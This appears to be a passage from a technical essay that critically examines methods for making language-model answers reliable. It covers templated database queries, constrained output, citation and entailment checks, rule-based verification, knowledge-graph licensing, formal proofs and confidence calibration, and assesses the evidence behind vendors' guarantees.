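The Apple system took about a year to develop and then ran for roughly two years, which shows that a small team can build such a system and keep it running. Sales staff used it to get recurring figures they had previously requested from analysts. Wu gives no numbers for accuracy, speed or use, because the report excludes company data. Wu also regrets that the team never measured how often the system answered directly, asked for more details or offered other questions.

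The team also tried two designs in which a language model writes the query. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of questions and queries that the template system had produced. They never deployed it, because they had no way to tell its wrong queries from its right ones. The second was an agent that used tools to look up store names and dates before writing a query. By the end of the project, this agent was replacing the template system.

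Wu sees this outcome as support for the original principle, because the database still did the arithmetic and the record of tool calls left a partial audit trail. This argument is only partly convincing, since a model that writes the query influences the value, which the perimeter invariant forbids. Wu's own comparison also lists a fluent wrong answer as the agent's typical failure. The agent in the conference example left the arithmetic to a database too. Wu's team gave up the guarantee but gained coverage, and Wu ranks the agent's coverage as the broadest of the three designs.

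Wu recommends the template design only when users cannot inspect the query, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. None of these conditions applies to an analyst who reads SQL and is investigating something odd in familiar data. They constantly ask new questions and check the results, so a model that drafts queries would serve them better.

### Declining without a confidence score

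Wu's system abstains structurally, since it declines any question for which it has no template. A system that abstains statistically would write a query for such a question and decline if the query seemed too likely to be wrong, for instance because several attempts disagreed.

A statistical system releases wrong answers that happen to score well, while a structural system releases them when a question seems to fit a template but means something else. Lowering the threshold of a statistical system quickly raises its answer rate but usually lets through more errors. The builder of a structural system has to write more templates to answer more questions, which is slow but doesn't make the existing templates less reliable.

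In practice, the distinction is less sharp than Wu's definitions suggest. The Apple system selected a template using both the types of detail in the message and a score for how similar the message was to each template's wording. If two templates needed the same details, such as one for opening stock and one for closing stock, the similarity score could decide between them. The kernel therefore included a statistical judgement, and the system relied on the user to catch mistakes in that judgement.

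Wu would like to combine the methods, using templates where they fit and a language model with statistical abstention for other questions. The system would choose between them by checking whether a template matched, so it would not need a confidence score for that decision. But if both kinds of answer look the same on the screen, users who have learned to trust the template answers will probably trust the model's answers just as much.

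### Tractable questions and valid queries

Researchers were restricting questions to gain reliability long before current language models. In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) proved a guarantee for PRECISE, a program that turned English questions into SQL without templates. The guarantee covered a class of questions they called semantically tractable, roughly those whose words match up with the database in an orderly way.

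PRECISE used a lexicon that linked words to the tables, columns and values of a database. A question was tractable if the program could divide it into terms from the lexicon with only fillers such as "the" left over. Each term had to match a different element of the database, and each value had to belong to a different column. The question also needed a word such as "what" or "which", and the matches had to agree with the grammar of the sentence.

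Popescu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" In their jobs database, "HP" could be a company or a computer platform, but "Unix" could only be a platform. Since the question can use each column only once, HP must be the company. When two readings remained, PRECISE asked the user to choose. "Systems analyst jobs", for example, could mean jobs with that title or analyst jobs in the field of systems.

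Their theorem states that PRECISE is sound and complete for tractable questions, given a lexicon and an account of which words in the sentence go together. "Sound" means that the program returns only interpretations that satisfy the matching rules, which is a narrower meaning than in Imamura's work. "Complete" means that it returns all such interpretations. Whether one of them is what the user meant depends on the lexicon and the grammatical analysis.

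In tests with several hundred questions for each of three databases, the program answered 97 percent of the questions about restaurants, 88 percent of those about jobs and 77.5 percent of those about geography. All its queries agreed with the ones an expert had written. It also made no errors on 70 new questions per database from graduate students. It avoided errors partly by declining any question that contained a word it did not know. For instance, it would not answer "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" was not in its lexicon. The two systems it was compared with ignored parts of questions they could not analyse, and gave wrong answers as a result.

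The next year, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, in *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, called the theorem "clearly an idealization" and measured how much PRECISE's performance depended on the theorem's assumptions. They used 448 questions about air travel, of which 95.8 percent were tractable. When people corrected the grammatical analysis by hand, PRECISE returned the right query, sometimes among a few alternatives, for all of that 95.8 percent. With an off-the-shelf parser (a program that analyses grammar) trained on newspaper text, the figure fell to 61.9 percent. For example, the parser labelled "list" as a noun, although people asking about flights use it as a verb. Some retraining and automatic correction raised the figure to 94.0 percent.

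The theorem held at both 61.9 percent and 95.8 percent because it assumes a correct grammatical analysis, which the newspaper parser often did not provide. Popescu and colleagues also note that PRECISE will misread a question if the user gives a word a meaning that is not in the lexicon.

Constrained decoding restricts what a language model can write instead of what a user can ask. Wu gives the example of PICARD, a 2021 method for generating SQL, which rejects any partial query that cannot be continued into a valid one. After the word "FROM", for instance, the model can only write something allowed there, such as the name of an existing table. The finished query is certain to follow the rules of SQL and to use tables and columns that exist, but it may not answer the user's question. PICARD would have accepted the conference query, which was valid SQL over real tables.

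Constrained decoding mostly removes errors that the database would have caught anyway, such as a reference to a non-existent column. It can also hide errors. Suppose a model is about to generate a query that uses a "net sales" column the database lacks. Without the constraint, the query would fail with an error message. If the constraint leads the model to use "gross sales" instead, the query will run and return a plausible but wrong figure.

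### Jev, a model with a fixed set of answers

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, restricts output further and writes no text. A developer gives it information, such as a customer's message, along with questions and their possible answers. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), Jev could at launch estimate the probability that a statement is true, choose one of up to 255 options, or give a rating on a scale. For choices and ratings, it also returns a probability for each possible answer.

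In TypeSafe's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, founder Almeida (2026) writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". According to the post, developers define the possible outputs in advance, the model never makes type errors (outputs of the wrong form), and every answer comes with calibrated probabilities.

The claim about type errors is credible, because a program that can only select from a list cannot return anything else. The guarantee is also useful, since software that sends messages to the billing, shipping or engineering team will never receive the name of a team that does not exist. But Jev can still send a billing complaint to engineering, and even a program that always chose "billing" would never make a type error.

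A wrong label is a false answer stated as fact, so it is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The claim that Jev cannot hallucinate is true only if "hallucinate" means producing something outside the list. Neely (2026) makes this point in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calling "no hallucinations" under these conditions "close to a definitional guarantee".

In TypeSafe's own tests, Jev's accuracy averaged 67.8 percent across four business workflows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was equally accurate but cost about 300 times as much. Botmonster Tech reports that the reference answers came from two other AI models, not from people. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) therefore objects that the tests measure agreement with other models instead of correctness. Some of Jev's answers may have been marked incorrectly, so its true accuracy could be higher or lower.

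*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) provides a better check, using a public set of messages that already had labels. Jev had to assign each message to one of 77 categories, and every answer was a valid label. Answers to which it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44 percent of the time. Answers to which it gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5 percent of the time, and the other 2.5 percent count as false confidence whatever probability threshold a guarantee uses.

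*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) explains why TypeSafe cannot promise calibration to every customer. Suppose that emails with a certain wording are spam 70 percent of the time at one company and 20 percent at another. Given the same email and instructions, Jev returns the same probability to both companies, so it can be right for at most one of them. Developers can test Jev on their own data and choose when to send a case to a person, but any assurance comes from their tests, not from the architecture.

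Jev also cannot choose the right answer if the developer has left it off the list. An option such as "none of these" helps, but the model still has to select it when it applies. The confidence value that accompanies a choice summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). If the right option is missing and one of the others gets a much higher probability than the rest, the confidence will be high even though the answer is wrong.

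Wu's system has a fixed list of questions and computes each answer with a query that a person designed, whereas Jev has a fixed list of answers and uses a learned model to choose between them. Under Wu's rule, Jev could help identify the question but could not supply the value that the user acts on.

TypeSafe's refund example is close to this arrangement. Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies a limit. If the code is correct, no ineligible customer gets a refund, whatever Jev returns. But an eligible customer who only asked how refunds work might get one. Wu extends the perimeter invariant to actions by letting a model propose an action but not determine which one the system carries out. Here, that would mean asking the customer to confirm the refund first.

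### Deciding whether a question is covered

Let $T$ be the list of questions that a system can answer. A program can always determine whether a fully specified question is in $T$ by looking it up. But users write messages in their own words, so the system has to select a question $g(u)$ in $T$ for each message $u$, or decline. A correct template and correct data ensure a right answer to $g(u)$. The user gets a right answer to the question they had in mind, $m$, only if $g(u) = m$.

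The system can get this wrong in two ways. It may decline even though $m$ is in the list, which lowers the answer rate, but the user knows that it declined. Or it may select a question other than $m$, and the user then gets an answer to the wrong question unless they notice the error. Suppose the system selects the wrong question for 40 out of 1,000 messages, and users notice 30 of these errors when they read the restated question. The other ten users will each get an accurate answer to a question they did not ask. Wu does not report how often the Apple system selects the wrong question or how often users notice, though the paper proposes a study of how often they notice.

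A better language model would reduce these errors, but no program could remove them all by reading the message alone. Two people can type "phone sales in Riverton" when one wants the number of phones sold and the other wants the revenue. A program given only those words must treat both messages alike, so it will misread at least one unless it declines to answer or asks for clarification. The Apple system also used each person's past questions, so if someone nearly always asked about one city, it could interpret a new question as being about that city. That interpretation is often right, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

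A request just outside the list is particularly risky. Suppose a user asks for "phone sales in Riverton excluding returns", and the only matching template includes returns. An interpreter with no place to record "excluding returns" may drop the phrase, and the remaining words fit the template exactly. The system then asks the user to confirm "What are the phone sales in Riverton?", and the user may well do so without noticing the omission. None of Wu's four roles is required to account for every word of the message. PRECISE did require this, and would have declined the request if "excluding" or "returns" had been missing from its lexicon.

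A builder can avoid interpretation by having users select a question from a menu. The Apple system partly did this by suggesting questions from its template list on its home page and in autocomplete. Someone who picks one of these has supplied a member of $T$, but they may still misunderstand what it means. They also lose the freedom to ask in their own words, which is usually the reason for using a language model.

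### A definition that makes the guarantee empty

A builder could also define the covered set as the questions that the system answers correctly:

$$C = \{q : \text{the system answers } q \text{ correctly}\}.$$

Any system would satisfy a guarantee that covers only the questions it answers correctly. Sikaria's agent, working from table definitions alone, answered about 34 of 107 business questions correctly. If we call those questions covered, it has a perfect record. That record doesn't help a user judge the next answer, because nobody can know whether a question is covered until they know whether the answer is right. No test can refute the guarantee either, because any question the system gets wrong is excluded from the set.

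Few builders would write this definition down, but defining coverage as "questions the system understands" has the same effect if the builder can decide after a wrong answer that the system did not understand the question. Jev's claim becomes irrefutable through the definition of an error instead. If only an answer outside the list counts as a hallucination, a wrong label from the list cannot count against the claim.

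Popescu and colleagues identified the tractable questions by running PRECISE and counting the ones it answered. This was not circular, because PRECISE could still have answered a question with a query that was wrong when compared with the expert's. It never did, which is real evidence of the program's accuracy. The test could not have refuted the theorem, because the theorem takes the lexicon as given, and any misread word would have counted as an error in the lexicon.

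For a system like Wu's, defining the covered set as every question that the system restates and the user confirms would avoid circularity. A report of 140 phones in a store that has 20 would then count against the guarantee, as it should. The builder might still blame some errors on users who confirmed the wrong question. To settle those cases, a tester needs a record of what each user wanted to know, made before the user saw the restated question.

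## Checking an answer before it is released

A template system controls its answers by leaving most questions unanswered. To answer those questions too, a builder can let a language model write freely and then test what it wrote. A release check is a test outside the model that an answer must pass before the user sees it. If the answer fails, the surrounding program can ask the model for a new one or decline to answer.

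AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a company rule that makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked there for more than 12 months. Suppose a full-time employee with six months' service asks about leave, and an AI assistant that has read the staff handbook wrongly replies, "Yes, you are eligible." The most common release checks would not stop this answer, though some would.

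### Citations and quotations

The weakest check tests only whether a cited source exists, but it still catches many errors. *GhostCite* (2026) extracted 331,809 citations from the output of language models and found 50.29 percent of them invalid. Manual inspection of 400 citations it had marked invalid confirmed that 392 were wrong, so the check rarely rejects a real source.

A stronger version tests whether the citation points to an actual passage. Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature for its Claude models. The developer supplies documents, which the program normally splits into sentences. Claude writes an answer with markers that refer to some of them, and the program converts each marker into a location and copies the text there. Anthropic promises that "citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This promise is credible because the program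 looks up the location and copies the text itself.

The same copying step guarantees that quotations are exact. The programmer Simon Willison credits this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting. A system can also let the model write a quotation and then search the source for the same words. A quotation that is copied or passes this search is certain to be in the source, and a user can quickly compare it with the answer.

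Neither check tests whether the passage supports the answer. The assistant could wrongly tell the employee with six months' service that they are eligible while quoting the handbook's rule accurately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), a different Wu from the designer of the template system. The study found that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of a retrieval system and found that a model can cite a passage for a statement it did not take from that passage.

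In a later version of its documentation, Anthropic writes that citations "return the exact passages that support each claim". The copying step cannot guarantee that a passage supports a claim, which is a stronger property than having a valid pointer. Anthropic also warns developers who use citations to extract data that a value may come back without one. A builder who wants a citation for every claim has to add a check for missing ones.

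### Models that judge support

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. An entailment model, which may be a small classifier or another large language model, estimates whether a passage entails a claim. Given the handbook's rule, a good model would reject the answer that someone with six months' service is eligible.

Passing the check shows only that a second model judged the answer to be supported. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft answers are unsupported, and the checker rejects 90 of those along with 45 of the 900 supported ones. The system then releases 865 answers, of which 10 are unsupported. The check reduces the share of unsupported answers from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent, but it does not guarantee that any single answer is supported. The improvement will be smaller if the checker tends to misread the same passages as the model that wrote the answers.

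A checker usually works on one claim at a time, so a program must first split a long answer into separate claims. It might split "The store closed because sales fell" into "the store closed" and "sales fell", find support for both, and never test whether one caused the other. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking and found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

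### A gate built from three signals

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that estimates support without an entailment model. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- $A$ is self-consistency. The model answers three times, and $A$ is the share of answers that agree with the majority.
- $P$ is paraphrase stability, the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one.
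- $C$ is citation coverage, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents.

The gate computes a support deficit,

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3},$$

and blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. Hintsanen combined this gate with an instruction telling the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The composite system declines if either the model or the gate does.

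The main test had 50 questions, ten from each of five regimes: the documents contained the answer, the answer was absent, two sources contradicted each other, the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen ran three older OpenAI models under four conditions, for a total of 600 trials. A hallucination here is essentially an answer when the system should have abstained. The table gives the hallucination rate, with the share of correct answers and correct refusals in brackets.

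| Model | Neither | Instruction alone | Gate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% (62%) | 0% (98%) | 20% (80%) | 0% (98%) |
| GPT-4o | 30% (70%) | 0% (98%) | 18% (82%) | 0% (98%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% (50%) | 6% (94%) | 24% (76%) | 4% (96%) |

Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism was sufficient alone, but the table only weakly supports this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for two of the models and reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucinations from three questions to two, so combining them helped on only one question out of 150 in this test. The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refuse one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone did not cause these refusals, but they remained in the composite system.

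The gate did worst when sources conflicted. It let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer 70 percent of those questions, because each model picked one source and kept repeating what it found there, and none of the signals detects that another document disagrees. Hintsanen reports that $A$ was at least 0.67, $P$ at least 0.46 and $C$ at least 0.26 in these cases. Even if all three were at their lowest, the deficit would be 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

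A second test gave better evidence for the gate. Hintsanen asked 100 questions without any documents and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. With the instruction alone, GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 questions, but with the gate it declined all 100. A gate in the surrounding program does not depend on the model following instructions. However, $C$ is zero when there are no documents, so an answer can pass only if $A$ and $P$ add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. The gate is therefore likely to refuse even when the answer is right, and the test's scoring could not reveal this problem. The composite system also needs about 22 model calls per question.

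### Translating an answer into rules

A rule engine calculates whether an answer is supported, rather than leaving that to judgement. AWS sells one called Automated Reasoning checks as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The customer uploads a document, and the service turns it into variables and logical rules that the customer can review and test. When an assistant answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into values for those variables. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then compares the values with the rules.

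When a full-time employee with 18 months' service is told "Yes, you are eligible", the translation has three parts: the employee is full-time, their service is 18 months, and they are eligible. The solver searches for a case in which the rule and the first two parts are true but the third is false. There is none, so the result is VALID.

The rule covers only employees with more than 12 months' service, so it is consistent both with the claim that the employee with six months' service is eligible and with the opposite claim. The solver therefore returns SATISFIABLE, not INVALID, and a developer who blocked only INVALID answers would release the wrong one. To get INVALID, the developer needs a second rule that excludes people with 12 months or less. AWS advises developers to rewrite a SATISFIABLE answer, ask the user for more details or add a caveat. The service returns findings but doesn't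 block answers, so the developer's program has to act on them.

AWS has described the guarantee offered by its Automated Reasoning checks in several ways. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offered "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules". The technical reference, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, defines a VALID result as one where the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". The user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, has the narrowest wording, limiting the guarantee to "the parts of the input captured through policy variables".

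The user guide's wording is the accurate one. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the result may be VALID. The service will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells developers to treat such parts as a warning.

In *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% verification accuracy, providing provable assurance". The provable assurance applies to the solver's step, which is exact. The 99 percent figure applies to the translation, which language models produce and which AWS acknowledges may contain errors. In the research paper on the product, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025)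 report "soundness" above 99 percent on their benchmarks. In Imamura's sense, a system is either sound or not, so this figure is an observation from tests.

To catch mistranslations, the service measures how many of the translating models agree, and the customer sets the level of agreement required. Agreement is useful evidence, but the models can share a mistake. If a variable for months of service has a vague description, they might all record "two years" as 2, and the solver would then reason correctly from the wrong length of service. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

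Translation is easier when claims are mostly arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which uses a solver to compare financial claims with companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

### The Licensing Oracle's perfect scores

A system can also check answers against a knowledge base. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km". The language model receives the relevant part of the graph with the question, and a separate program extracts the claims from its answer as triples. If any of these triples is missing from the graph or breaks a rule such as "a tributary must be a river", the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it releases the answer.

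The graph had 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The test questions came from the same data. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the system abstained only when appropriate, gave no false answers to questions the graph could not support, and licensed only correct answers. A smaller test about influence among philosophers gave the same results for abstentions and false answers.

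These scores follow almost entirely from how the test defines them, so a score below perfect would mostly have indicated a bug in the program. An abstention counts as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, and the system abstains under that same condition. The system cannot release a claim that is missing from the graph, so it has almost no way to give a false answer where the graph has none. The reference answers come from the same data as the graph, so a licensed claim will match them as long as it addresses the question. The evaluation also assumed that claims are extracted perfectly, although a learned model extracts them and can make mistakes.

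The test therefore shows that the answers agreed with the graph, not that they were true. Ackermann and Emanuilov disclose that a language model filled in about 15 percent of the graph's attributes. If the model invented a river's length, the oracle would approve that length as fact, and the reference answers could contain the same error. The oracle scored much lower on one measure whose result the definitions did not guarantee, rejecting only half of the claims that broke its rules.

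The check probably helped. With the oracle, the system answered 89.1 percent of questions correctly, about the same as a retrieval system without it (89.5 percent). If the other scores are right, the oracle turned nearly all the remaining answers into refusals, while the retrieval system, which could not abstain, got its remaining questions wrong. But this evidence comes from one run per system on different numbers of questions. It is too little to support the conclusion Ackermann and Emanuilov later drew from it, that only external validation can eliminate hallucination.

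Their published procedure also has two flaws that better data would not fix. If the extraction program finds no claims in an answer, the system has nothing to reject and releases the answer unchecked. The procedure also tests whether each claim is in the graph, but not whether the claims answer the question. If a user asks how long the Colorado River is, a model could reply that its source is 2,743 metres above sea level, and the answer would pass because that claim is in the graph. Similarly, a user who meant the Colorado River in Texas could get the length of the other one. Ackermann and Emanuilov list ambiguous names among the problems their system cannot yet handle.

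A true and relevant statement can still mislead. If a user asks whether a medicine is safe and the system replies that no patient in the trial died, the user may conclude that it is safe, even though many patients may have become ill. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a limit of formal methods, which test whether a statement follows from the evidence but not what a reader will infer from it.

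### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean takes a precisely written statement and its proof, and tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it or how many attempts failed first. This is the strongest release check available because it rejects any proof that contains an error of reasoning.

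The formal statement may still differ from the intended one. Suppose someone wants proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The proof would be correct even though the program is useless, because the statement omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

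*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) studied this gap using security requirements at Amazon. One example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, certificates on both sides of the connection, or certificates plus a signed token that authorizes payments. A valid proof that the service meets the first version would not reassure a card company that requires the third.

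A translation of a sentence into a formula counts as unsafe if it doesn't give the assurance its role requires. For a rule that a system will enforce, the translation is unsafe if the formula allows cases that the original sentence forbids. A common way to choose a translation is to generate many and take the most frequent meaning. Its choice was unsafe in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged.

Their own method uses a solver to arrange the candidate formulas from strict to loose. It then searches for a rule to enforce, starting with strict formulas that a language model judges sufficient and moving towards looser ones. At each step, the model judges only whether the extra cases the looser formula allows still satisfy the original sentence. If it wrongly answers no, the system keeps a stricter rule than necessary, which is inconvenient but safe. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. The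 method was safe in all 20 cases. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, the choice was unsafe in 25 percent of cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30 percent.

Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that their method always selects a safe formula, provided the language model accepts only correct steps. In a further 152 statements, they confirmed three unsafe selections, and there may be more because they inspected only the selections that another model had flagged. These failures are consistent with the theorem because the language model accepted a step it should have rejected, so the theorem's condition was not met.

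Proofs about existing software require more translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that translate a program, the property a developer cares about and the program's environment into a language a verifier can check. The paper warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, because formal proofs do not cover all of these translations. It suggests that users review the translations for mistakes.

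### When the stored fact is wrong

Checks against a document, a graph or a set of rules all assume that the reference is right. If an employee handbook is out of date, an assistant can quote it exactly, reason correctly from it and still mislead the employee. The risk grows when a system writes its own references, as many AI agents now do when they condense past conversations into short facts and store them in memory for later use.

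In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with an agent that granted or denied access to computer systems. In the simulated conversations, someone mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Her real access level was later reduced to viewer. When the conversation included this change, both products updated their records and the agent made no wrong grants. When the change was made outside the conversation, both kept an unqualified record that Alice had been promoted to administrator. The agent then wrongly granted 69 percent of her requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem, even though nobody had attacked the system or deliberately given it false information.

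Such a record would pass every check against stored material because it exists, a program can quote it word for word, and it entails that Alice is an administrator. If the system adds it to a knowledge graph, a check like the Licensing Oracle would license it.

Kwon also tested five models with different wordings of the false record. When the record gave Alice's clearance as "admin" without qualification, every model wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. Adding a forged reference to an official "system of record" made no difference. When the record described her as "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none, and the other three models granted between 24 and 40 percent. The agents responded mainly to how confident the wording was, and much less to the source of the information. The memory products rewrote hearsay as fact, which removed the cue that would have made the agents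 cautious.

Storing each remark word for word keeps that cue, but this doesn't help if the original remark was confident and wrong. Labelling the records "unverified" only reduced the wrong grants. Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped them, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

The most effective remedy was to let the agent also consult a staff directory. With this second source, the three models tested never granted access wrongly or referred a request unnecessarily. Kwon made the directory correct by design, so the experiment shows only that an accurate second source helps. If the directory had been filled from the same outdated records as the agent's memory, the two would have matched and the agent would still have let Alice in.

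## Computing confidence from the system's own records

A release check passes or stops an answer and leaves records that the surrounding program can look up. These records include how many passages passed the check, how strongly each one supported its claim, and whether repeated runs gave the same answer. Many builders compute a confidence score from them and show it to the user instead of prompting the model for a confidence estimate.

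System designers have good reason to avoid the model's own confidence figure. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), Henry, Pradhan and Popovic report that when engineers at Cisco had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose Wi-Fi faults and state its confidence, it gave exactly 0.95 in 71 percent of cases. A figure that hardly varies cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. Giving the model a search tool may not help, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools systematically make AI agents overconfident.

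Stated confidence still carries some information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to rate its answers. The ratings separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.71, which is a rough standard for the alternatives to beat. They also altered the model's internal activity and found that it forms an assessment of its answer before it is asked for one, and that this assessment contains more than the probabilities of the words in the answer.

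### What the program can record

The table lists six common mechanical signals and shows how the wrong answer in the parental leave example, which overlooked the 12-month service rule, could still score well on each.

| Signal | What the program records | How the wrong answer could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Verified passages | How many passages contain a claim that passed an entailment check | Several passages describe the leave correctly, but none mentions length of service |
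| Entailment score | How strongly a checking model rates a passage's support for a claim | The checking model overlooks the 12-month condition |
| Retrieval similarity | How closely a passage resembles the question | The passage covers parental leave for a different group of staff |
| Agreement | How often repeated runs, or different models, give the same answer | Every run overlooks the same condition |
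| Searches issued | How many searches the model made | The first search finds a misleading page, and the model stops there |
| Length of deliberation | How much the model writes while reasoning | The model jumps to the wrong answer |

A builder can guarantee that the program computes a confidence score correctly from its records. This doesn't ensure that high scores go with right answers, which the builder can only check by scoring answers already known to be right or wrong.

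Two older measures come directly from the model's output. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which many commercial models do not reveal. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. (The original method also weights each answer by its probability.) If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69. Semantic entropy is thus a refined measure of agreement, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

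### Turning a score into a probability

A builder needs a set of past answers labelled right or wrong to work out how likely an answer with a given raw score is to be right, because a raw score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance.

The simplest method is binning. The builder groups answers with similar scores and uses the share of right answers in each group as the probability. If 190 of the 200 answers in a bin are right, a new answer in that bin gets 95 percent. This estimate is itself uncertain, and the Wilson interval is a common way to express by how much. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ answers, the interval is

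$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. For 190 out of 200, it runs from about 91 to 97 percent. For 19 out of 20, which gives the same 95 percent, it runs from about 76 to 99 percent.

Logistic regression fits a smooth curve instead of separate bins:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}.$$

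The labelled answers determine $a$ and $b$. This method needs fewer answers than binning, but it assumes the curve has the right shape. It can also take several signals at once, each with its own weight. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies the same idea to labelled agent runs, using features of the entire run, such as the number of steps and how the agent's confidence changed between them.

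Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose three bins of 100 answers, in order of rising score, contain 70, 66 and 91 right answers. The drop from 70 to 66 breaks this assumption, so the method merges the first two bins and gives the answers in both a confidence of 68 percent.

These methods can correct calibration, but they cannot make a score distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if it didn't already. If a score is unrelated to correctness, a good mapping will assign every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy. The mappings also do not guarantee a limit on errors; that requires a threshold chosen by a conformal or similar procedure.

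### PROBE, a composite of three signals

Henry and colleagues built PROBE to diagnose Wi-Fi problems from packet captures, recordings of the messages that a device and a network exchange. One capture stopped halfway through a four-message login. The language model Sonnet concluded that the user had entered the wrong passphrase, although a human expert saw that the evidence was inconclusive. PROBE's confidence score was meant to identify doubtful diagnoses without relying on the model's own assessment.

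Sonnet examines each capture in three runs with different instructions and proposes three diagnoses in each run. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gives a second opinion. Claude Opus 4.1 then compares the leading diagnoses with the capture and writes the final one. Meanwhile, the surrounding program calculates four quantities between 0 and 1:

- $E$, evidence validity, is the share of cited frames that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items marked as supporting the verdict.
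- $S_{\text{frames}}$ is how far the three runs agree on the most important frames.
- $S_{\text{verdict}}$ is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.
- $A$ is how far Sonnet and Llama agree on the verdict and the important frames.

The composite confidence is

$$C = 0.75\,(0.40E + 0.30S_{\text{frames}} + 0.30S_{\text{verdict}}) + 0.25A.$$

The plan was to accept diagnoses that score at least 0.70 and send the rest to a person. Henry and colleagues tested PROBE on 104 cases from 87 captures, since a capture with two expert reviewers counted as two cases. They compared each confidence measure with the diagnostic errors it was supposed to predict.

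| Confidence measure | Diagnosis | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | One Sonnet run | 16.3% | 0.57 |
| Composite | Majority vote of the Sonnet runs | 25.0% | 0.55 |
| Composite | Full pipeline | 4.0% | 0.41 |

The composite varied much more than the stated confidence, but it was no better at predicting errors. Its highest value was 0.625, so the planned threshold would have sent every case to a person. The paper's 96 percent "auto-accept" rate comes from accepting diagnoses without using the score.

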